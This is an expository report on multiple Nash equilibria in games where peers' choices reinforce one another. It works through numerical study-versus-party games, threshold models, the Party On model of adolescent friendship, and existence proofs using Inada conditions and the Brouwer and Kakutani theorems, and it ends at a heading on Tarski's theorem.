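# Multiple Nash equilibria when peers' choices to study or socialise reinforce one another

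## Games in which students' choices reinforce one another

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, such as a student's choice between going out and studying. An evening out is worth more when friends come too, and a student who expects an empty bar has good reason to stay in and study. When each person's reason for doing something grows stronger as others do it, a group can settle into more than one lasting pattern. Everyone in one year group may go out on Thursdays while everyone in another stays in, even if the two groups have exactly the same tastes. Economists call this a game with multiple Nash equilibria, after the mathematician John Nash. They have used similar models for riots, the spread of new technology and recessions, and much of the theory that applies to students comes from that work.

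### Six against ten

Suppose the 101 students in a class all choose at the same time between studying and going out. Studying is worth 6 to a student whatever the others do, and going out is worth 10m, where m is the share of the other 100 students who go out. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a student values about the evening. But it is realistic that only the value of going out depends on the others. Lleras-Muney, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Party On*, base their model of how teenagers spend their time on the observation that "one cannot party alone, but one can study alone".

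| Share of others going out (m) | Studying pays | Going out pays | Gain from going out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 | study |
| 0.3 | 6 | 3 | −3 | study |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | either |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | +2 | go out |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | +4 | go out |

The students are the players in this game, and the number each one ends up with is that player's payoff. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. The last column of the table lists the best response for each value of m. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, each a best response to the rest. In *Games on Networks*, Jackson and Zenou (2012) express this condition as an inequality, meaning that no player would get a higher payoff by switching actions while everyone else's stayed the same.

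Two outcomes pass this test. In the no-party equilibrium, nobody goes out, so m = 0. Studying yields 6 and going to the bar alone yields 0, so everyone studies. In the all-party equilibrium, everyone goes out because m = 1 and going out yields 10, compared with 6 for studying. An outcome can be an equilibrium even if every student would prefer another. Here they would all rather have 10 than 6, but a student in the no-party equilibrium cannot get 10 by acting alone.

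A third equilibrium lies between these two at m = 0.6, where both choices give a payoff of 6. Suppose that students expect this week's turnout to match last week's. If about 70 in 100 went out last week, going out looks worth 7, so the students who stayed in change their minds and turnout rises until everyone goes out. If about 50 in 100 went out, going out looks worth 5, and turnout falls until nobody does. The share 0.6 is the tipping point, an unstable equilibrium that separates the starting points that lead to one stable equilibrium from those that lead to the other. It is an equilibrium only if students choose at random. If every student went out with probability 0.6, each would expect 6 from either choice and have no reason to change. If students make definite choices instead, some will always want to switch near this share. When exactly 61 students are out, the 40 at home each see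 61 classmates out and would get 6.1 by joining them. When exactly 60 are out, each of them sees 59 others out, gets 5.9 and would rather have studied.

### Complementarity and externality

The example depends on the fourth column of the table, where the gain from going out, 10m − 6, rises with m. This is strategic complementarity, which means that a player gains more from raising an action when others raise theirs, so best responses slope upward. The term comes from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1985 paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer about firms that compete in more than one market. The opposite case is strategic substitutability, in which a player gains less from an action when others take it. If two roommates can share one textbook, each has less reason to buy it once the other has.

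An externality is different from reinforcement, because others' actions can change a student's payoff without changing what the student gains by choosing one action over another. Suppose that the party is loud, and that the noise takes 5m off everybody's evening, at home or at the party. Studying now pays 6 − 5m and going out pays 10m − 5m, or 5m. The difference between them is still 10m − 6, so the best responses, the equilibria and the tipping point of 0.6 are unchanged. But the all-party equilibrium now pays each student 5, against 6 in the no-party equilibrium, so the noise has reversed which is better for the class. The all-party outcome is still an equilibrium because a student who studied while everyone else went out would get only 1.

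The complementarity disappears but the noise remains if the alternative to studying is playing loud music in one's own room, which is worth 7 with or without company. The noise again lowers everyone's payoff by 5m. Playing music gives a student 1 more than studying, whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium everyone plays music and gets 2, although they would all get 6 if everyone studied. Students can therefore end up with a bad outcome even when there is no second equilibrium to move to. An agreement to study works in the noisy party game because students have reason to keep it once they expect others to, whereas in the music game every student has a reason to break it.

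Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, illustrates the distinction with two everyday cases. Two people about to pass each other on a path do not care which side they use, but each needs to know what the other will do. A motorist will drive whether or not a neighbour drives, but would prefer the neighbour off the road. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, build the same distinction into the payoff function they use for a wide class of games. The function includes a term that depends only on other people's actions. This term can take any form without affecting anyone's best response.

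### Hockey helmets, riots and recessions

Schelling's article opens with the hockey player Teddy Green, who had suffered a serious head injury from a stick. Players interviewed afterwards still went without helmets. One told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he did it because the other players did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling plotted the payoff to each choice against the number of people making one of them. If the curves cross so that each choice pays more than the other once enough people make it, there is an equilibrium at each end and a threshold in between. The two-action game has this form, with one payoff flat at 6 and the other rising from 0 to 10 and crossing it at 0.6.

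Schelling argued that people can be trapped at the worse end, each waiting for the others to move, but that getting out may need no compulsion. It takes enough people switching together, and sometimes it takes only talk. In the class of 101, a group of 62 who agreed to go out would each have 61 companions and get 6.1, better than studying, and the remaining 39 would then want to join them. (Readers who go back to the article should know that Schelling uses "complementarity" for something else, a situation in which people are better off when the population splits between the two choices.)

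The people in Schelling's model are all alike, but Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, let them differ. He borrowed the idea of a threshold from Schelling's earlier work on residential segregation. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before that person will. In the two-action game, everyone has a threshold of 0.6. If studying were worth only 2 to some student, that student's threshold would be 0.2.

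In Granovetter's best-known example, the people in a crowd of 100 have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 rioters. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

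In general, an equilibrium is a share r for which F(r) = r, where F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below r. When a share r is acting, exactly that share is willing to act. In the second crowd, this condition holds at 1 rioter and at 100. The riot stopped at 1 because it started from nobody; if a second person had somehow joined in, it would have grown to 100. The effect also occurs in less artificial crowds. Granovetter gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just beyond that value, it jumps to nearly 100.

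Granovetter lists going to college and leaving a dull party among the other decisions that might work this way. He also uses the riot to warn that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. The same warning applies to students, since a class that never goes out may be full of people who would love to go out.

Economists studying unemployment developed similar models. By the 1980s, several had shown how an economy could get stuck at a low level of activity. One model was based on the search for trading partners and another on increasing returns to scale. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, showed that these models had the same basic structure. Each of several identical agents chooses an effort level between zero and some maximum, and each agent's payoff depends on its own effort and everyone else's. Cooper and John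 distinguish spillovers, their term for externalities, from strategic complementarity. A spillover is the effect of others' effort on an agent's payoff, while strategic complementarity is the effect of others' effort on the agent's marginal return to effort.

They show that strategic complementarity is necessary for several symmetric Nash equilibria, in which all agents do the same thing. It is not sufficient, because the best response must also rise at least one-for-one with the others' effort somewhere. Mild peer influence on its own therefore leaves a group with one equilibrium.

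How the equilibria compare depends on spillovers. If more effort by others always raises an agent's payoff, every agent prefers the equilibria with higher effort. A group at a lower-effort equilibrium is in what Cooper and John call a coordination failure, where everyone would gain if all changed together but no one gains by changing alone. The original two-action game fits this description when the class is stuck at no-party. The noisy version fits less well, because a bigger party harms the students who study and benefits those who go out.

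Cooper and John's theorem assumes that payoffs vary smoothly and that equilibrium efforts lie strictly between the limits. The two-action game does not meet these conditions, because the best response jumps from one extreme to the other at m = 0.6 and both stable equilibria are at a limit. The theorem also concerns only symmetric equilibria, in which everybody behaves alike. Complementarity is necessary for several equilibria of this kind, but not for several asymmetric ones. The roommates with the shared textbook have two equilibria, one in which the first buys it and one in which the second does, although their choices are substitutes.

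This contrast depends on how the actions are ordered. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, describe a standard trick for turning substitutes into complements in two-player games by reversing the order of one player's actions, so that "not buying" is the higher action for one roommate and "buying" is the higher action for the other. Echenique, in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, proves that, with some qualifications, every game with multiple equilibria has complementarities under some ordering of the actions, and concludes that complementarity alone predicts very little. This is less of a problem for students' choices, because the ordering is given in advance, with more hours out counting as the higher action for everyone. The claim that an extra hour out becomes more valuable when classmates also spend an extra hour out is then a substantive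 one about students, and it may be false.

### What remains to be worked out

The two-action game is easy because its whole solution fits in a short table. Real students divide a day between study, friends and rest, so a fuller model must let them choose hours and specify how each hour's value depends on the hours others choose. Economists must then prove that such a game has an equilibrium. Some games have none in definite choices: if Ana wants to spend the evening wherever Ben is, and Ben wants to avoid Ana, one of them always wants to move. Complementarity is the defining feature of supermodular games, for which economists can prove under weak conditions that an equilibrium exists.

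Jackson and Zenou discuss a "majority game" in which players copy what more than half of their friends do. One of their examples is attending a party. Everyone attending is an equilibrium, and so is nobody attending, but some friendship networks also have equilibria in which only part of the group attends. A complete analysis has to find all of these equilibria and determine which would survive a small disturbance.

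A model with multiple equilibria also needs a rule for which one to expect, and the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't provide one. *When the Norm is Wrong* (2026), a study of social norms and the take-up of microfinance, notes that such a model's predictions about changed circumstances are unreliable unless it specifies how an equilibrium is selected. Theorists have proposed several criteria, among them risk dominance, which favours the action that does best when a player has no idea what an opponent will do. Many applied researchers avoid the problem by assuming that peer effects are small enough to leave only one equilibrium, but this rules out the multiple equilibria that this report examines.

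Granovetter's warning makes the theory hard to test. Two classes with different habits may be at different equilibria of the same game, or their students may simply be different. Experimenters can address this by setting the payoffs themselves and observing what groups of volunteers do. Researchers with data on actual students don't observe the payoffs, so they need another way to tell the two explanations apart.

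## Writing down the game: hours for study, friends and rest

Over a term, students decide how many hours to spend with friends, and those hours come out of study or sleep. In the June 2020 working paper of *Party On*, Lleras-Muney and colleagues model this choice for teenagers at school. They derive the complementarity between classmates' choices from how friendships form, whereas the two-action game assumed it. With a few simplifications, their model becomes a game with one choice per student and three equilibria that a reader can check in a few lines.

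### Dividing up the day

Each student divides one unit of time between studying (H), socialising (S) and solitary leisure (L), such as sleeping or watching television, so H + S + L = 1. Studying produces education and socialising produces friends, and both raise the student's earnings in adulthood. The payoff is the logarithm of those earnings plus the student's enjoyment of socialising and leisure. Because of the logarithm, a given percentage change in earnings always changes the payoff by the same amount.

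A student who studies for H units of time can expect a × H units of education, where a is the amount learned per unit of time. The value of a depends on the student's own ability and on what the classmates are like, since some classmates may make learning easier. It does not depend on how long the classmates study, although it does in some other economists' models.

Friendships take time from both sides. The probability that student j names student i as a friend is

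p × Sᵢ × Sⱼ

where p is the probability that the two take to each other if they meet. It is higher for students who resemble each other. Suppose p is 0.5 and j spends 0.2 of the day socialising. If i goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of a friendship rises from 0.02 to 0.04. If j spends 0.4 of the day socialising, the same change by i raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.08, so i gains twice as much. If j never socialises, i gains nothing.

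If all of a student's classmates stopped socialising, an hour of socialising would therefore produce no friends, while an hour of study would produce as much education as before.

The enjoyment of socialising, however, depends only on the student's own hours. In the equations, a student enjoys an evening in an empty bar as much as one in a full bar, whereas going out alone was worth nothing in the two-action game. Company affects only the friends a student makes, so all the complementarity in *Party On* comes from friendships and what they are worth later.

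### The best response

When students have divided their time as well as they can, they cannot gain by moving a little of it from one activity to another. If they spend some time on all three activities, two first-order conditions must hold, one for study and one for socialising:

rₑ × a = marginal value of leisure

marginal enjoyment of socialising + rₛ × (sum over classmates of p × expected Sⱼ) = marginal value of leisure

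Here rₑ is the proportional gain in earnings from a unit of education, and rₛ is the gain from one more friend. "Marginal" refers to the last small amount of time spent on the activity.

The left side of the first condition does not depend on how classmates spend their time. A student therefore takes the same amount of leisure whether or not classmates party, and any extra time with friends comes entirely out of study.

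Since both left-hand sides equal the marginal value of leisure, they also equal each other:

marginal enjoyment of socialising = rₑ × a − rₛ × (sum over classmates of p × expected Sⱼ)

Lleras-Muney and colleagues assume that more socialising is always enjoyable, but each hour adds less enjoyment than the one before. If a student expects classmates to socialise more, the right-hand side falls. The student then socialises for longer, until the enjoyment of the last moment has fallen by the same amount. The best response therefore slopes upward. If friends did not raise earnings, rₛ would be zero, the classmates' hours would drop out of the condition and there would be no game.

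### Private tastes

In the 2020 model, students know their classmates' visible characteristics, but only their own tastes for socialising and leisure. They therefore have to act on how much time they expect each classmate to spend socialising. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each student has a plan that specifies a choice for every taste the student might have, and each plan is the best on average, given the other students' plans and possible tastes.

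The probability of a friendship rises in proportion to the time a classmate spends socialising, so only the expected amount of that time matters. A student responds in the same way to a classmate who will certainly spend 0.3 of the day socialising and to one who is equally likely to spend 0 or 0.6. An equilibrium is therefore a list of expected socialising times, one per student, that equal the average times students choose when everyone responds to the list. A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one such list exists.

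### Evidence on friends and earnings

The data come from Add Health, a survey that began with American school students in 1994–95 and followed them into adulthood. Students could name up to five friends of each gender. Lleras-Muney and colleagues used these nominations to test whether friendship takes time from both students or only from the one named. How well the student doing the naming fits in with the rest of the year group affects how much that student socialises, so it should affect the nominations if both students' time matters, but not if only the named student's time does.

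Across almost 22 million pairs of students, they measured how far the student who might name the other differed from the whole year group in race, gender, age and years at the school. All four measures helped to predict whether that student named the other, even after allowing for the differences between the two. Students who differed more from their year group in gender were less likely to name any given classmate, while those who differed more in race, age or years at the school were more likely to.

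The model does not predict a sign, so either result would have supported it. A simpler explanation for the positive signs is that a student with few similar classmates may more readily name those few as friends, however anyone spends their time. Lleras-Muney and colleagues acknowledge that the test works only if a student's similarity to everyone else has no direct effect on how easily a particular pair become friends. The test is therefore weak evidence for coordination, and their December 2023 revision omits it.

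The main finding concerns rₛ. In the version published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026, Lleras-Muney and colleagues estimate that one more friend in adolescence raises adult earnings by 7 to 14%. (The abstract of the 2020 working paper gave a much smaller figure, about 10% for five to six friends.) Simply comparing popular and unpopular teenagers would not establish this, because the two groups differ in other ways that affect earnings.

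They therefore use differences in age. For example, one student aged 13.5 might have classmates aged 13 and 14, while another of the same age has classmates aged 13.2 and 13.8. Both groups have the same average age, but the second student is closer in age to their classmates and will probably make more friends. In the December 2023 revision, which gives the same range of 7 to 14%, Lleras-Muney and colleagues apply this idea to 10,605 people whose earnings they observed between the ages of 24 and 34. When the average age gap between a student and the rest of the grade was a year larger, about one fewer classmate named that student as a friend. On average, 3.4 classmates named each student.

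Age gaps may also affect schooling. To remove the effect that comes through schooling, they assume, based on earlier research, that a year of schooling raises earnings by 5 to 15%. Their main estimate is then that each additional friend raises earnings by 9.3 to 13.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 22.4%. A second way of using the age gaps gives 6.5 to 9.6%, with an interval that includes zero. An ordinary regression gives only 2.5%. All the larger figures depend on the assumption that age gaps affect earnings only through friends and schooling.

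The evidence thus favours a positive rₛ, though its size is uncertain. In the model, a positive rₛ makes best responses slope upward if teenagers take the benefit into account when deciding how to spend their time. The evidence does not establish that the slope is steep enough for several equilibria.

The survey data fit less well with the idea that time with friends comes entirely out of study. In the 2020 working paper, Lleras-Muney and colleagues found that students who often spent time with friends had more friends than other students and did not complete significantly less schooling. Frequent drinkers also had more friends, but completed about 0.35 fewer years of schooling than comparable students who drank less. These are only associations, but they suggest that how much socialising reduces study depends on the kind of socialising, some of which may include studying together.

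### How the model changed

Lleras-Muney and colleagues revised the model as well as the estimates. The versions differ in ways that matter for counting equilibria.

| | June 2020 working paper | December 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates' tastes | private | known to everyone |
| Solution | Bayesian Nash equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
| Probability of friendship | p × Sᵢ × Sⱼ | any function that is zero unless both students socialise |
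| Marginal utility | positive and diminishing | diminishing, and unlimited at zero |
| Several equilibria | possible, but only one if peer influence is weak enough | possible, with no-party and all-party as examples if marginal utility is limited at zero |

The most important change is in the fourth row. An Inada condition is the assumption that the first moment spent on an activity has unlimited marginal value, so everyone spends some time on it. Lleras-Muney and colleagues impose such conditions on socialising, leisure and study in the later version, and an intermediate draft has them too. In a footnote to both, they explain that without these conditions, it could be that nobody parties because nobody else does, or that everybody parties all the time because everybody else does. They add that there may also be several equilibria in which students divide their time between studying and socialising.

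In the 2020 version, Lleras-Muney and colleagues impose no Inada conditions. They note that there may be several equilibria, and show in an appendix that there is only one if the return to friends and the chances of friendship are small enough. The example in that appendix has a sign error which, as printed, makes students socialise less when their classmates socialise more. The error does not affect the limit on peer influence, because that limit concerns only the size of the effect.

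Inada conditions let economists work with the two equalities above and ignore the corners, where a student spends no time on some activity. But they are a strong assumption for socialising, because they imply that a student would spend some time at the bar even when certain that nobody else would come. The smaller game below drops them because it is meant to explain why nobody goes out, and they would rule that outcome out.

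### A smaller game

Suppose that all students are alike and that everyone spends the same part of the day on leisure. Count the remaining time as 1, and let S be the share of it that a student spends socialising, with the rest going to study. M is the average share that the other students spend socialising. With invented numbers, the payoff has three parts:

- Study is worth 2.6 per unit of time, or 2.6(1 − S) in total.
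- The enjoyment of socialising is 2S − S²/2. The first moment is worth 2 per unit of time, and later ones are worth less.
- Friendships are worth 2SM. The 2 combines the number of classmates, the chance that two students take to each other and the value of a friend.

These add up to 2.6 − 0.6S − S²/2 + 2SM. The 2.6 is the same in every outcome, so it can be left out. The payoff is then

−0.6S − S²/2 + 2SM

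The 0.6 is how much more a student gains from study than from the first moment of socialising when nobody else is out. The term S²/2 makes each further hour of socialising less attractive than the last, and 2SM is the complementarity. Apart from its numbers, the game differs from the full model only in keeping leisure fixed, whereas a student in the full model who had given up all study might start to cut into sleep.

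The derivative of a student's payoff with respect to S is −0.6 − S + 2M, so the payoff is highest at S = 2M − 0.6. Since S must lie between 0 and 1, a student does not socialise at all if M is 0.3 or less, and spends all the available time socialising if M is 0.8 or more. Between those values, the best response rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in M.

In an equilibrium where everyone does the same, S must equal M. If nobody socialises, the formula gives −0.6, which the limit raises to 0, so no-party is an equilibrium. If everyone socialises all the time, it gives 1.4, which the limit lowers to 1, so all-party is an equilibrium too. These two are corner equilibria. Between the limits, S = 2S − 0.6 has a single solution, S = 0.6, which is an interior equilibrium. In the two-action game, 0.6 was an equilibrium only if students chose at random, but here every student can spend 60% of the available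 time socialising.

### Same equilibria, opposite ranking

A nuisance such as noise can reverse the ranking of the equilibria here too, as it did in the two-action game. If other people's parties cost each student 1.5M, at home or out, the payoff becomes

−0.6S − S²/2 + 2SM − 1.5M

The last term does not depend on S, so the best response and the three equilibria stay the same. The payoffs do not.

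| Share of time everyone spends socialising | Payoff without nuisance | Payoff with nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no-party) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 (interior) | 0.18 | −0.72 |
| 1 (all-party) | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Without the nuisance, all-party is the best equilibrium for everyone. With the nuisance, the all-party payoff falls from 0.9 to −0.6 and no-party becomes the best. The ranking reverses once the nuisance lowers the all-party payoff by more than 0.9M. All-party is still an equilibrium, because a student who stayed in alone would get −1.5.

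A researcher who observed only how students respond to each other could work out the best response, 2M − 0.6, but would learn nothing about the 1.5. Two classes could therefore behave identically in every situation but be better off in different equilibria.

*Party On* has no nuisance term, so a classmate who socialises more can only help a student, by making friendships more likely. As in Cooper and John's model, equilibria with more socialising are therefore at least as good for everyone as those with less. A student in a more sociable equilibrium could always cut back to the amount they would choose in a less sociable one, and would do at least as well as in that equilibrium because their classmates socialise more.

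This conclusion follows from assuming that classmates' socialising does no harm, which there is some reason to doubt. Carrell, Hoekstra and Kuka (2018), cited by Lleras-Muney and colleagues, found that disruptive classmates worsen people's labour-market prospects as adults, partly by lowering test scores. Going out is different from disrupting class, but a year group that parties hard could well be more disruptive.

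### Other ways to set up the game

Whether to model actions as all-or-nothing or graded depends partly on the question. Going to a particular party is a yes-or-no decision, while a week's socialising is a number of hours. Intermediate amounts make sense here because the term S²/2 makes socialising less enjoyable the more of it a student does. Without that term, the payoff would be S × (2M − 0.6), and even if students could choose any number of hours, they would not socialise at all when M was below 0.3 and would socialise all the time when it was above 0.3.

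Graded actions are also harder to measure. Add Health recorded broad answers, such as how often students saw their friends in the past week, but not hours. This is one reason Lleras-Muney and colleagues did not estimate their full model.

Whether tastes are private makes little difference as long as they are similar. Suppose the cost is 0.4 for half the students and 0.8 for the other half, instead of 0.6 for everyone, and students know only their own cost. They respond to the average socialising time they expect, M, so their best responses are 2M − 0.4 and 2M − 0.8. No-party and all-party are still equilibria. In the interior equilibrium, the first group spends 0.8 of its time socialising and the second spends 0.4, so the average is still 0.6. Larger differences can matter more, because the no-party equilibrium disappears if some students would go out even alone.

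Peer influence can also take a different form. In the game so far, company makes socialising more valuable. Students might instead dislike being different from their classmates, whatever the classmates do. To represent this, replace the payoff with

−0.6S + S²/2 − (S − M)²

where the last term is a penalty for standing out. Multiplied out, this is −0.6S − S²/2 + 2SM − M², which is the original payoff minus M². The extra term depends only on the others, so the best response and the three equilibria are the same as before. But all-party now pays −0.1 and no-party pays 0. Students who conform would be slightly better off if everyone stayed in, while students who enjoy company would be much better off if everyone went out, and nothing in their behaviour would distinguish the two groups.

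In the conformity version, however, the sign of S²/2 is now positive, so apart from the penalty, each hour of socialising is more attractive than the one before. If enjoyment diminished instead, the sign would be negative, the best response would be (2M − 0.6)/3, and no-party would be the only equilibrium. A heavier penalty would not restore the others. It would bring students' choices closer to the average, but their best response would still rise by less than the average does. With a penalty of this form and diminishing enjoyment, the wish to fit in cannot produce several equilibria on its own.

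## Proving that an equilibrium exists, with and without Inada conditions

A reader can solve the two numerical games by hand because all the students in them are alike. If every student has different tastes and friends, there is one best-response equation per student, and all the equations have to hold at once. Usually nobody can solve them on paper, and a computer search can fail to find a solution even when one exists. Economists therefore begin by proving that an equilibrium exists.

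Proofs that an equilibrium exists often assume Inada conditions, as the later version of *Party On* does. These conditions simplify the algebra but are not needed for existence, which depends on the set of possible choices and on how each student's best response changes with the choices of others. Different theorems cover best responses that vary smoothly and those that jump.

### How an Inada condition rules out zero

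The condition is named after the economist Ken-Ichi Inada, who introduced such assumptions in 1963 for models of economic growth, where they keep an economy from ending up with no capital. Under the condition, a student always spends some time on the activity, because the first moment is worth more there than in any other use. If the condition holds for every activity, the student spends some time on each and can shift a little time between any two in either direction, so the first-order conditions hold as equalities.

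The Inada condition requires the marginal enjoyment of socialising to grow without limit as socialising time S approaches zero, but enjoyment itself can stay finite. Both ln S (the natural logarithm of S) and √S meet the condition. An academic term without any socialising would be infinitely bad for a student whose enjoyment includes ln S, whereas with √S the lack of socialising would contribute 0 to enjoyment.

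Without the condition, a student may choose zero, and an inequality replaces the equality. Write v(S) for the marginal enjoyment of socialising and R for the return in friends from one more unit of it. As before, a unit of study is worth rₑ × a. A student who studies does not socialise at all if

v(0) + R ≤ rₑ × a

so that even the first moment with friends is worth no more than the study it replaces. In the continuous game, where students choose the share S of their time to spend socialising, v(S) is 2 − S, R is 2M and study is worth 2.6. The inequality becomes 2 + 2M ≤ 2.6, which holds when M is 0.3 or less.

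At the other limit, a student gives up study if the last available moment with friends is still worth at least as much as the first moment of study:

v(T) + R ≥ rₑ × a

Here T is the time left after leisure. It equals 1 in the continuous game, so the condition is 1 + 2M ≥ 2.6, or M ≥ 0.8. In the full model, T is the time left once a student has taken leisure up to the point where its marginal value is rₑ × a. Any socialising beyond T takes time from sleep.

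These inequalities also show when the corners are equilibria for a whole class. If nobody else goes out, R is zero, so no-party is an equilibrium when v(0) is at most rₑ × a for every student, meaning nobody would go out alone. An Inada condition on the enjoyment of socialising makes v(0) infinite, which removes this equilibrium however much students gain from study.

### Cutting off the formula

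In the 2020 version of *Party On*, Lleras-Muney and colleagues write the best response using the inverse of the marginal utility function. The first-order condition gives the marginal enjoyment that socialising must provide, rₑ × a − R, and the inverse function converts this into an amount of time. In the continuous game, marginal enjoyment is 2 − S, so the inverse is 2 minus the required marginal enjoyment.

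The formula can give values of S below 0 or above 1, because marginal enjoyment only falls from 2, when S is 0, to 1, when S is 1. If M is 0.1, the condition requires a marginal enjoyment of 2.4, which no amount of socialising provides, and the formula gives −0.4. If M is 0.9, the condition requires 0.8, and the formula gives 1.2, which is more than the time available. Values below 0 must therefore be replaced with 0, and values above 1 with 1.

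Lleras-Muney and colleagues (2020) leave out this step, although they assume only that marginal enjoyment is positive and diminishing, which allows such cases. The step is easy to add, because a continuous function stays continuous when it is cut off at fixed limits, and their existence proof needs only continuity. An Inada condition on socialising would solve the problem only at the lower limit, since a student who valued parties enough could still want to spend more than the whole day on them.

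### Several equilibria despite the condition

To see what the condition changes, add 0.05 ln S to the payoff in the continuous game:

0.05 ln S − 0.6S − S²/2 + 2SM

The extra term raises the marginal value of socialising by 0.05/S. This is only 0.05 for a student who socialises all the time, but it has no limit as S approaches zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.05/S − 0.6 − S + 2M = 0. In an equilibrium where everyone does the same, S equals M, and the equation becomes

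S² − 0.6S + 0.05 = 0

The solutions are 0.1 and 0.5. All-party is still an equilibrium, because at S = M = 1 the derivative is 0.45, so a student would socialise more if the day were longer. No-party is no longer an equilibrium, but the game still has three equilibria.

As before, the middle equilibrium is a tipping point. If classmates spend 0.4 of their time socialising, a student's best response is about 0.34. The best response to that is 0.27, and repeated responses lead down to 0.1. If classmates start at 0.6, the responses rise to 0.67, then 0.81, then 1. So the equilibria at 0.1 and 1 are stable, and the one at 0.5 is unstable.

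If we replace 0.05 with a general coefficient c, an interior equilibrium satisfies c = S(0.6 − S). The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.09, at S = 0.3. If c is above 0.09, there is no interior equilibrium and only the all-party equilibrium remains.

| Coefficient of ln S | Lowest equilibrium | Tipping point | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.583 | 1 |
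| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | none below 1 | none | 1 |

The row for 0.01 matters when an economist assumes an Inada condition for convenience. The condition holds there, but students at the lowest equilibrium still spend less than 2% of their time with friends. An observer would not distinguish this from no-party, and the class is stuck in much the same way as before.

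The all-party equilibrium exists in every row because study has no Inada condition in this game. Adding 0.02 ln(1 − S) to the payoff supplies one, since 1 − S is the time spent studying. Every student then divides the day between study and friends, and all the first-order conditions hold as equalities, but there are still three equilibria, at about S = 0.095, 0.555 and 0.95. Inada conditions on both activities therefore do not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

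Whether an unlimited slope rules out the no-party equilibrium depends on which part of the payoff has that slope. With the logarithm, a student enjoys the first moment at the bar even when it is empty. Suppose instead that only company makes that moment valuable, and replace 2SM in the original game with 4M√S. If M is even slightly above zero, the first moment has unlimited marginal value and every student goes out for a while. But when M is exactly zero, the term vanishes and staying in is best, so no-party is an equilibrium again. The equilibria are 0, about 0.135 and 1.

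### Brouwer's theorem and continuous best responses

An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a set of choices that the best responses leave unchanged. Brouwer proved that a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. In a finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and it is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

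When M is a single number between 0 and 1, the theorem can be pictured by plotting the best response to M as a curve from the left side of a square to the right side. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, where the best response to M is M itself. A curve with a break can miss the diagonal. For example, if students want solitude, so that each goes out when fewer than half of the others do and stays in otherwise, the curve drops from 1 to 0 at the halfway point and never touches the diagonal. There is then no equilibrium in which everyone makes the same definite choice.

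Lleras-Muney and colleagues (2020) apply Brouwer's theorem to the list of expected socialising times. Each time lies between 0 and 1, so the possible lists for 101 students form a 101-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex. For any such list, averaging each student's best responses over the possible tastes gives a new list in the same cube, provided that best responses are cut off at 0 and 1. Small changes in expectations change these averages only slightly, so the map from the old list to the new one is continuous. It therefore has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. The argument does not require the times to be above zero.

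Working with expectations also helps because an average can be continuous even when each student's choice jumps. In the two-action game, suppose each student's value of studying is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 7, and students know only their own value. A student goes out if 10M exceeds that value. The expected share going out is therefore 0 for M up to 0.5, (10M − 5)/2 for M between 0.5 and 0.7, and 1 for higher M. This function is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies. Its fixed points are 0, 0.625 and 1. The theorem guarantees that at least one exists, but does not show how to find or count them.

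### Kakutani's theorem and ties

If all students value studying at 6 and know it, the best response in the two-action game is not continuous, because it jumps at the tipping point, where both choices are equally good. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to cover such ties by allowing several best responses to the same situation. A fixed point is then a combination of choices in which each student's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The theorem requires each set of best responses to be non-empty and convex. It also requires that if a sequence of choices are best responses to a sequence of situations, and both sequences converge, the limiting choice is a best response to the limiting situation.

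Letting students choose at random satisfies these requirements. At 0.6, going out with any probability from 0 to 1 is a best response, and this range is convex. It fills the gap in the curve with a vertical line, so the curve must meet the diagonal. In 1950, Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can randomise. This holds even if Ana wants to be where Ben is and Ben wants to avoid her. If there are two places to go and neither of them otherwise prefers one, each tosses a coin to pick a place in equilibrium.

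This result is not very satisfying for the two-action game, because the equilibrium that the theorem guarantees could be the one at 0.6, where students choose at random whether to go out. If students must make definite choices, the only best responses at the tie are 0 and 1. That set is not convex, so Kakutani's theorem no longer applies.

Ties of this kind also arise when students choose hours. Suppose that going out at all in the continuous game requires a taxi fare worth 0.02. Below M = 0.4, an evening out is worth less than the fare. At M = 0.4, a student is indifferent between staying in and spending 0.2 of the time socialising, but any amount in between is worse, because a shorter evening would not be worth the fare. The best response therefore jumps from 0 to 0.2, so neither Brouwer's theorem nor Kakutani's applies, even though the choices lie on a continuous scale.

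### Tarski's theorem and upward jumps

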